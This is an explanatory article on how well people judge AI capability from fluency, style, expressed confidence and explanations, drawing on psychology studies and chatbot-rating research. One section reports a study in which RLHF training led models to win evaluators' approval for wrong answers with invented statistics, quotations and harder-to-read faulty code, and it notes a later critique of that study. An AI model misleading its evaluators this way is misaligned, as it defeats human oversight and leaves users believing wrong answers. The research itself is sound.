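# How reliable are people's informal impressions of an AI system's intelligence?

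## What is an informal impression, and what would make it reliable?

An informal impression of an AI system is a judgment of what the system can do that someone forms from conversation, use, demonstrations or hearsay, without a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. A benchmark has both, so anyone can rerun it and compare different systems' scores. Most people never run a benchmark, and instead decide that a chatbot is clever or useless after asking it a few questions or watching a colleague use it.

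More formal assessments also rest at least partly on these impressions. AI developers ask their own staff whether a new model seems dangerous, researchers ask specialists for estimates, testers write up what happened when they tried to make a system misbehave, and executives tell investors and legislators what their systems can do. How much to trust this testimony depends on how well people can judge ability from the things they happen to see. Since at least the 1950s, psychologists have been studying how people judge one another's abilities.

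### What the judgment is about

Suppose the owner of a small business asks a chatbot to work out the tax she owes, and the reply looks good. She might conclude that the figure is right, that the system can do tax work, or that the system is intelligent. People easily move from one of these conclusions to the next, but the conclusions require very different evidence. She could check the figure against the tax rules in an hour, but to find out whether the system can do tax work, she would need to test it on a range of tax problems with known answers, including hard ones.

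Intelligence in general is harder still, because there is no agreed test of it for machines. Among people, scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, so a single overall score has some use. It would be a mistake to assume, without testing, that a machine's abilities are related in the same way. In an essay on chatbots, Naomi Michalowicz takes up the psychologist Jacqueline Goodnow's 1984 proposal to treat intelligence as a quality that observers attribute to people who display intelligent behaviour. Michalowicz argues that this happens mainly in conversation. That seems a fair description of what happens when a chatbot strikes someone as bright.

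People also confuse a system's performance on one occasion with its capability, meaning what it can do when someone prompts it well and gives it the tools it needs. A bad answer may come from a vague question or a missing document, so it is weak evidence that the system lacks the ability. A good answer is stronger evidence of ability, since it shows that the system can produce such an answer at least once. It doesn't show how often the system can do so, and if the same problem appeared in the training data, the answer may mostly reflect memorization.

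### Two ways of being right

A judge can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely the judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or able systems from less able ones, whatever the judge's overall level of confidence.

Say a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right. Anna's confidence in them averages 80%, so she is overconfident by 20 points. But she gives the right answers 90% on average and the wrong ones 65%, so her numbers do carry information about which answers to double-check. Ben says 60% for every answer. He is perfectly calibrated over the whole batch and equally confident in right and wrong answers, so he has no discrimination at all. Someone who knows Anna's habit can correct for it by marking her down. No correction will get more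 out of Ben's numbers than the overall success rate. (If the question were how much to rely on the chatbot across the board, Ben would be the better guide.)

The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* draws the same distinction but calls discrimination "sensitivity." It describes both people and language models as only modestly good on either measure when they rate their own answers.

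### The lens model

People can't observe an ability such as competence directly, so they infer it from cues, which are observable features such as fluency or a confident tone. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, building on an analogy of his colleague Fritz Heider, pictured the judge as looking through a lens made of these cues. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik’s Lens Model* that each cue is linked to both the trait and the judgment. The strength of the first link is the cue's validity, and the strength of the second is how much the judge uses the cue. Judgments suffer when the two differ, for instance when a judge relies heavily on a cue that has little to do with the trait.

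In an early application from 1955, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. He then compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was .47, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

In 1964 several researchers turned the picture into an equation, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, use to pool five decades of studies. Take a batch of cases in which both the true trait and the judge's ratings are known. Fit one linear formula that predicts the trait from the cues, and a second that predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues. Accuracy r, the correlation between ratings and trait, then breaks down like this:

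r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- Re is how well the cues predict the trait. It describes the setting, and no effort by the judge can raise it.
- Rs is how well the cues predict the judge's own ratings. A judge who rates the same evidence differently on Monday and on Friday has a low Rs.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues in roughly the proportions that the trait calls for.
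- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the judge picks up something real that the researcher's list of cues omits, or combines the cues in some non-linear way that happens to be correct.

Suppose someone chats briefly with each of forty AI systems and rates their skill at tax questions by their fluency, detail and confidence of tone. If Re is 0.6, Rs is 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is zero, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43. If skill and ratings both follow a bell curve, this person would pick the better of two systems about 64% of the time.

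Suppose a new generation of systems then arrives in which the weak ones write as smoothly as the strong ones, and Re falls to 0.1. The judge applies the same weights just as consistently, but her accuracy is now 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.07. She picks the better of two systems 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Keeping G at 0.9 is generous, because the right weights may well have changed too.

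People probably can't tell from their own impressions whether the cues they rely on are any good. Across the 259 task settings that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, neither the judges' consistency nor how closely their weighting of the cues matched the cues' actual weights had any real correlation with how predictable the setting was (.08 and −.01). People were about as consistent when the cues were poor as when they were good. So a firm impression, or one that someone would form again tomorrow, is weak evidence that the cues behind it mean anything.

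Asking more people helps little when the cues they rely on are uninformative. Averaging many people's judgments cancels out their individual inconsistencies, which in effect pushes Rs towards 1. This raises accuracy from 0.43 to 0.54 in the first version of the example, but only from 0.07 to 0.09 in the second, because everyone is reading the same uninformative cues. According to *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, lens model research has found that inconsistency typically limits human judgment more than bias does, which is encouraging only where the cues are decent.

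Setting C to zero usually makes little difference. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.05, which would add only about 0.02 to the first result. A judge with real inside knowledge could have a higher C, and a C of 0.3 would add 0.14. Such knowledge is one way for informal judgment to catch something that a researcher's list of cues leaves out.

The equation has two relevant limits. Because r is a correlation, it measures how well a judge tells better systems from worse ones, not whether the ratings are too high or too low overall, so a judge who rates every system twice as highly as it deserves can still have a high r. The equation also describes how judgments turn out but explains little about how people reach them, a criticism that *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* makes of this whole line of research.

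People's accuracy averaged r = .55 in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection of studies. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) found a lower average of .39, or .45 after correcting for measurement error and similar problems. It excluded studies that gave judges feedback, because people seldom get any in ordinary life. Experts and students were about equally accurate overall. The lower figure is probably the better guide to casual users of AI, who often never learn whether an answer was right.

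### How well people judge each other

Strangers can judge people's intelligence somewhat better than chance after seeing them briefly, and most of the information seems to be in speech. In *Convergence of Stranger Ratings of Personality and Intelligence with Self-Ratings, Partner Ratings* (Borkenau and Liebler, 1993), strangers watched a videotape of people who had taken an intelligence test. The strangers' ratings correlated with the test scores only if the videotape had sound.

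Gifford and Reynolds (2001) ran a full lens model study in *The Sounds and Sights of Intelligence*. They measured 13 audible and visible cues, and gave different observers sound and picture, sound alone, picture alone or a bare transcript. Five of the cues accounted for nearly half the variance in measured intelligence, which corresponds to an Re of just under 0.7. The observers were much less accurate. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann list correlations of .22, .30 and .38 for the three conditions with sound or picture, from groups of 7 to 28 student judges. Their table gives the .38 for picture alone, but Gifford and Reynolds report that observers did better with sound alone than with sound and picture, so the labels for sound alone and picture alone were most likely swapped. If so, seeing the speaker made the observers slightly less accurate, presumably because they gave weight to visible cues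 that had little validity.

Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a correlation of .22 to .38 means picking the more intelligent of two strangers between 57% and 62% of the time. That is better than chance, but not reliable enough for hiring decisions. Not every study finds this ability. *Intelligence is an illusion* reports a correlation of .12, not statistically distinguishable from zero, between first impressions in group social settings and scores on three intelligence tests.

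Some of the variation comes from the judges. Christoph Heine and colleagues had 198 people watch 50 one-minute videos of strangers doing things like reading out a weather report or explaining the word "symmetry", and rate the strangers' intelligence. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* that the more accurate judges tended to be more intelligent themselves, and relied on how clearly the speakers articulated and on the content and vocabulary of what they said. Most of the 198 judges were university students, many of them in psychology, so the general public may do worse.

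Judging what someone knows looks easier than judging their intelligence, and it is closer to what chatbot users do. In *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use* (2024), Bower, Han and colleagues had 100 people answer trivia questions in categories such as basketball or classic rock, and write short descriptions of pictures from the same categories. Another 160 people compared pairs of descriptions and guessed which writer had scored higher on the questions. They were right 65% of the time from a single description, and the median description was seven words long. With twelve descriptions, they were right 74% of the time. The practical ceiling was about 79%, which is how often scores on half of the questions would predict who did better on the other half.

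The main cue was specific detail, and it was valid. Writers who scored above 90% made about three times as many specific statements as writers who scored below 50%. But readers who knew little about a category gave credit for specific statements whether they were true or false. If a writer described a photograph as "Stephen King, the writer of *Jurassic Park*", the second detail would sound like extra knowledge to such a reader, even though Michael Crichton wrote that book. Only the more knowledgeable readers marked writers down for false details, and even they didn't do so fully.

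People can also estimate what someone knows from a single correct answer. Dubourg, Dheilly and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Nested Structure of Knowledge to Infer What Others Know*, told 848 American adults that another person had answered one trivia question correctly, and asked them to guess which of 14 further questions on the same theme that person had also got right. Of the guesses, 49% came within two points of the correct total, against 23% by chance. Participants who knew almost nothing about the theme did nearly as well, at 46%. This works because human knowledge is nested, meaning that people who know rare facts about a subject usually know the common ones too. For example, someone who can name an obscure moon can almost certainly name the planets.

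### Why this may not carry over to machines

The cues people use to judge intelligence have some validity when they judge other people, but the same cues may not work on a machine, because a cue's validity depends on the setting. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* describes the Brunswikian view that cues and traits are statistically related within a given setting, and that the mind tunes its judgments to those relationships. Everyone learned to judge intelligence from speech in a setting where all the speakers were human.

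A rich vocabulary or an easy command of detail is evidence of what a person knows because people acquire both slowly, mostly through the same reading, schooling and practice that build the underlying knowledge. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human text, much of it by people who knew their subject, and its training rewards it for producing similar text. It can learn to sound like an expert in law, medicine and plumbing whether or not it has the expert's competence in each. The next section discusses how far skill with language is separate from skill at reasoning. If every system writes well on every topic, good writing no longer helps to distinguish one system or topic from another, which is the case where Re falls to 0.1.

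Specific detail has the same weakness. In the study by Bower and colleagues, only about 14% of the specific statements were false, and writers had instructions to describe a picture in general terms if they lacked specific knowledge. Detail was a good cue partly because people who knew nothing mostly left it out. It becomes less reliable when a system fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible inventions, which would most mislead readers who cannot check them. Bower and colleagues warn that fluency and amount of detail are likely to mislead people about text from generative AI.

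It is less clear whether nesting holds for AI systems. Dubourg and colleagues trace nesting in people to factors such as the order in which schools teach a subject and the way advanced ideas depend on basic ones, and a model's training need not follow either. But common facts appear more often than rare ones in training text, so a model's factual recall is probably still somewhat nested. It seems much less safe to assume that a system that solves a hard problem can also solve the easy ones a person would have mastered first.

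The familiar cues may still be useful for judging machines. A system that contradicts itself within a paragraph is probably weak, and researchers can measure how valid any particular cue is. The cue that seems most likely to carry over from people to machines is whether the statements are true, which Bower's knowledgeable readers used. It bears directly on competence whether a person or a machine wrote the text, but only a judge who knows the subject or looks things up can use it.

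## Does well-written text make an AI system seem more capable than it is?

Readers who can't check whether a text is correct still notice how easy it is to read. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and in several experiments people took it as a sign that a statement was true or that its author was clever. Nearly everything a current chatbot writes is easy to read, so a bias like this would improve people's impressions of weak systems as well as strong ones.

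### Easy reading and judged ability

The best-known experiments on how readers judge an author are in Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006). In the first, Oppenheimer took excerpts from sample personal statements for graduate school and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Students then decided whether to admit the applicant, on a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance). The original excerpts averaged 0.67, and the versions with longer words averaged −2.1.

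The swaps may simply have made the writing bad, so later experiments varied the difficulty in other ways. In one, people read one of two published translations of Descartes, and those who read the plainer one rated the author's intelligence 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale. In another, readers rated an essay's author 4.50 when the essay was in Times New Roman and 4.04 when it was in a font that was hard to read.

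The effect reversed when readers could see that the difficulty had a cause unrelated to the author. Students who read an essay printed with low toner rated its author a full point more intelligent than students who read a clean copy. They had apparently tried to correct for the bad printing and overcorrected. Someone who knows that chatbots write smoothly might make the same mistake and underrate a good answer because it is polished.

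None of this is strong evidence. Each experiment had between 27 and 85 participants, all Stanford students, and the Descartes and font results would not be statistically significant at the usual two-sided 5% threshold.

The evidence that easy-to-read text seems truer is even weaker. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students statements that a city was in a particular country. The students judged slightly more of them true when the text colour stood out from the background, an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found no effect of colour contrast on judged truth in two online studies, although people read the high-contrast statements faster.

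A similar effect of wording also shrank in larger replications. An earlier study found that people believe "Dickens wrote the play" more readily than "the play is by Dickens", by 0.48 standard deviations. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the study twice in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, each time with about five times as many people, and found effects of 0.08 and 0.11.

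Ease of reading alone probably does little to make people believe a chatbot. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Christian Unkelbach proposes that people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth because they have learned that easy statements tend to be true. This may explain why the results vary so much. When a training phase in one experiment made easy statements mostly false, participants began to trust them less. On this view, the habit is reasonable where easy statements do tend to be true, and people can unlearn it elsewhere if someone tells them which statements were false.

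### Good language and good thinking

Good prose can also mislead people into inferring that anything that writes so well must be able to think. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, call this a fallacy and distinguish two abilities that it conflates. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as grammar and word meanings. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and a sense of what other people intend. They judged the models of the time to be surprisingly good at formal competence but patchy at functional competence.

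Part of their case comes from neuroscience. *Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the two competences use separate brain circuits, and that some people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still solve logic puzzles or compose music. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate circuits in an adult brain don't show that language and thought develop separately, and that language may shape thinking in ways that tests of people with aphasia don't measure.

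The objection seems fair, but it matters little here. Aphasia shows that thought can survive the loss of language, whereas the worry about chatbots is that they produce language without thought. Judging a machine requires knowing whether machines can be good at language without being equally good at thinking, and in 2023 they plainly could.

By late 2026 the strongest models both write well and reason well. Someone who infers from a leading chatbot's prose that it can reason will usually be right, but the prose is almost no evidence of that ability. Suppose there are 100 systems and all of them write well. If 30 of them can do tax work, a well-written reply has a 30% chance of coming from one of those 30. If 80 can, the chance is 80%. In both cases the chance depends only on how many systems have the ability, so someone who hadn't read the reply should give the same estimate.

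A strong model still makes mistakes, and it writes them up in the same clean paragraphs as its correct answers. So even a user who is right about the model's general ability can't use the quality of the writing to decide which answers to check.

### What raters notice

Ratings of chatbot answers give more direct evidence than experiments with fonts. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

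Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what affects people's overall rating of a text. One group of online workers checked 900 texts, most of them by AI models, for ten kinds of error, and a second group rated the same texts for quality. A refusal to answer lowered the quality rating most, while a factual error that the first group had spotted lowered it much less.

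The researchers then varied the tone by adding hidden instructions for a model to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, as though it didn't know the subject. They varied the complexity of the language in the same way. To estimate how many errors the answers contained, they checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The online workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers.

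The workers judged the cautious answers most harshly. They thought these answers had more factual errors than answers written with no instruction about tone, but the researchers counted fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. In this comparison, tone misled the workers about accuracy.

Across all the answers, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that an assertive tone caused the high quality ratings, since good answers may also sound more assured. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, though they acknowledge that these checks were not strictly unbiased. The models were also weak by present standards. The largest had 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Current models make fewer errors, and those errors are probably harder for an online worker to find.

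Complex language, by contrast, hardly changed the workers' estimates of factual errors, even though the researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers. Some features of style do tend to go with accuracy, and the workers missed one of them.

### Training for approval

Developers use human ratings to train models as well as to measure them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. If the raters like something other than correctness, the training will produce more of it.

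In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. For the story questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the story. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

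Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The table shows the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right (false approvals) and the share of all verdicts that were mistaken.

| Task and source of reward | False approvals, before → after | Mistaken verdicts, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
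| Story questions, public votes on chatbot answers | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

On the story questions, the trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics and quotations that looked relevant, and it no longer contradicted itself partway through an argument. This fits the idea that good writing hides errors, but the results for programs don't, because training made the faulty ones harder to read. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs passed.

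The study's main result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they call major bugs in the study's code. On the story questions, the reward model was not given the story, so it could reward arguments for sounding plausible but not for being true. The model being trained received a version cut so short that the answers to more than 85% of the questions were missing. Chandna and colleagues fixed the problems in one of the three settings, ran it again and found no support for the original claim.

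Those percentages don't measure the effect of ordinary RLHF. But the evaluators did make those errors, which supports a narrower conclusion. If training rewards a model for persuading a judge who can't check the facts, its wrong answers can become persuasive enough to fool people who have the source text but little time. It is unclear how often real training comes close to these conditions. Raters sometimes lack the time or knowledge to check an answer, but a competent developer wouldn't normally hide the source text from the reward model.

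Persuasive text may do less harm when readers see it for both sides. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people learned which of two answers a language model favoured, and some also read model-written arguments for each answer. Those who read both arguments moved less towards the model's choice and were more accurate when it was wrong. The average shift would have taken them from 50% to about 74%, compared with 83% for the others.

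### Style in public rankings

Many people take their impression of which AI system is best from a public ranking, and one of the best known consists of other people's impressions. On Chatbot Arena, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. A statistical model named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry turns the votes into a ranking. It gives every AI model a score, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between A's score a and B's score b:

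P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A gap of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring model a 62% chance, and a gap of 1 gives it a 73% chance. The scores can't be observed directly, so a computer estimates them by finding the set that makes the actual votes most probable. The ranking lists the models in order of these scores. Because the computer estimates all the scores together, a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one.

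The scores take in anything that wins votes, including length and layout. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group behind the ranking, set out to separate these from the rest by adding a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g·z))

Here z is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their combined length and then rescaled. Because of the division, a 20-word difference counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 words than between answers of 520 and 500. The number g is how much length helps, and LMSYS estimates it from the same votes as the scores. LMSYS also added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

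Suppose A and B are equally good, but A usually writes more and wins 56% of the votes between them. The first formula can fit this result only with a higher score for A. The second formula also uses all the other votes, including those where A wrote the shorter answer. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, g accounts for A's advantage and the two models get equal scores.

Length affected votes far more than layout did, with an estimated weight of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If these weights are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. The weight on lists rose to 0.111 when length was left out, which means that much of their apparent appeal was due to long answers tending to contain them.

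The ranks in August 2024 moved as follows, with ties sharing a rank.

| Model | All requests, before → after | Hard requests, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two models in the table that fell, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, were small, cheap versions of larger ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash, another small model, also fell, from 6th to 9th on all requests. Small models may have learned the style of large ones better than their abilities, but size can't be the whole explanation, because an older version of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 11th to 18th. The very top of the list hardly changed, so style didn't put the leaders there.

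The correction can also go too far. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and more often correct, and the formula would count some of that gain as an effect of length. LMSYS acknowledges this and suggests randomised trials as a remedy. The added terms also leave out some aspects of style. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that newer models had become more expressive.

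In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised second place on Chatbot Arena for one of them, Maverick. The version that earned the rank was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they published more than 2,000 of the match-ups so that readers could judge for themselves. When they added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. Anyone who had judged that version by the advertised rank would have badly overestimated it, though the two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop doesn't show how much style alone affected the ranking.

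Replacing human judges with AI models is faster and cheaper but doesn't solve the problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's preferences with those of reward models and AI judges on answers altered to be, for instance, vaguer or more heavily structured. The models generally favoured the altered answers more than people did, though the reward models' preferences on structure were fairly close to people's. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges chose the answer with headings and bullet points 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human readers did, and the fifth roughly matched the readers. That comparison used only 30 pairs of answers and two readers, one of them an author of the study. Preferring a clear layout isn't always a bias, since layout can make an answer more useful, but it is a mistake to treat that preference as evidence that the answer is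 correct.

### Checking finished-looking work

Unlike people who are asked to rate answers, ordinary users decide for themselves whether to check them. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), where "fluency" means skill in using AI, has some evidence on when they do. The company used an automated tool to look for 11 habits of careful use in 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude, all from one week in January 2026. Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool, in about 12% of these conversations.

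Users put more effort into instructing Claude in those conversations. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. The drop is a little surprising because artifact conversations had more back-and-forth refinement than the rest, and users who refined the work this way generally questioned Claude's reasoning far more often.

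Anthropic suggests that people may think work that looks finished doesn't need checking. But the study measured only whether there was an artifact, not how polished it was. The company also suggests that facts may matter less in designing a web page than in a legal analysis, and that users may check the work in ways the tool couldn't detect, such as running the program or showing the draft to a colleague. Running code is a better check than asking Claude to explain it, so some of the people who questioned Claude less may have tested its work more.

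## How do expressed confidence and explanations affect trust in an AI system's answers?

A chatbot's explanation of its answer helps only if readers can use it to tell right answers from wrong ones, even though asking for one can feel like checking the answer.

### What readers learn from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with three models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 online participants each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers told those with trivia questions not to look anything up.

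The researchers compared these ratings with the model's own confidence, which they measured using the probabilities a language model gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For multiple-choice questions, they rescaled the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D to add up to 1 and took the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. Trivia questions have no fixed options, so they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". Participants saw none of these numbers.

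The measure of calibration was expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort N answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. If someone gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being correct and 40 answers a 50% chance, and 60% of the first group and 50% of the second are correct, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

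The measure of discrimination was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer got the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ben, the imaginary judge who said 60% for every answer when 60% were right, has a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUC of only 0.5, because all his pairs are ties.

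The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' ECE and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs. In the table, the readers' first figure is for the model's default explanations, and the second is for explanations worded to match the model's confidence.

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers (default → matched) | AUC, model | AUC, readers (default → matched) |
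| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 → 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 → 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 → 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 → 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 → 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 → 0.689 |

The discrimination gap is large for all three models. Given one right and one wrong answer, readers of the default explanations had more confidence in the right one about 60% of the time, while the models' own probabilities were higher for it at least 75% of the time. In lens model terms, those probabilities were a fairly valid cue, but the explanations mostly didn't convey it.

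The calibration gap is less consistent, at about 0.16 and 0.14 on the multiple-choice questions, where readers mostly thought the models more accurate than they were, but only 0.02 on trivia. Some of the readers' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen questions right, compared with 85% of a wider sample. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would look overconfident. This can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2 did about as well on the chosen questions as on the full set (50% and 51%), and readers of its answers had the largest calibration error.

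The explanations were also rather one-sided because the researchers told each model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer, which invites a defence. A chatbot in ordinary use might express more doubt.

Participants who thought they knew a subject were not noticeably better at judging answers to questions about it. This is consistent with the finding by Bower and colleagues that knowledgeable readers notice false details, because Steyvers and colleagues relied on people's own ratings of their knowledge, and few participants seem to have had real expertise. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the same one as the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

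### Length and matched wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed another 179 people explanations conveying that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure. Each explanation came in three lengths. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]."

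Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence. Longer answers also have an advantage on Chatbot Arena, but people there choose the answer they like better, while these readers were judging correctness.

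The researchers estimated the effect of honest wording by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, for instance "not sure" when its confidence was low. This closed about two-thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM 2. The calibration gap shrank by about 70% for GPT-3.5 and half for PaLM 2, and on trivia the readers were better calibrated than the model.

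These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, still clearly better than with default explanations. According to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers thinks developers could train models to give explanations that let users gauge uncertainty, though the study only simulated this.

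However, better judgments of the model didn't lead to better answers. Participants could now see which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know the right ones. Outside an experiment, they could have looked up the right answers.

### What hedges do

The exact words used to express confidence strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. In the simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The difference between "I am sure it's" (84%) and "I'm sure it's" (88%) could reflect one person's response.

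In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to hedged answers when they are free to check them. They gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and the rest saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong. For two of the groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong.

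| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Willing to use the system (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but they also made people less willing to use the system. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, and these were not statistically significant. The two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results don't show that first-person wording works better. They did differ clearly in how willing people were to use the system.

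Participants' comments suggest a reason for that difference. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw first-person hedges cited limitations of the system, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. So first-person wording may lower someone's opinion of the system when impersonal wording of the same doubt would not.

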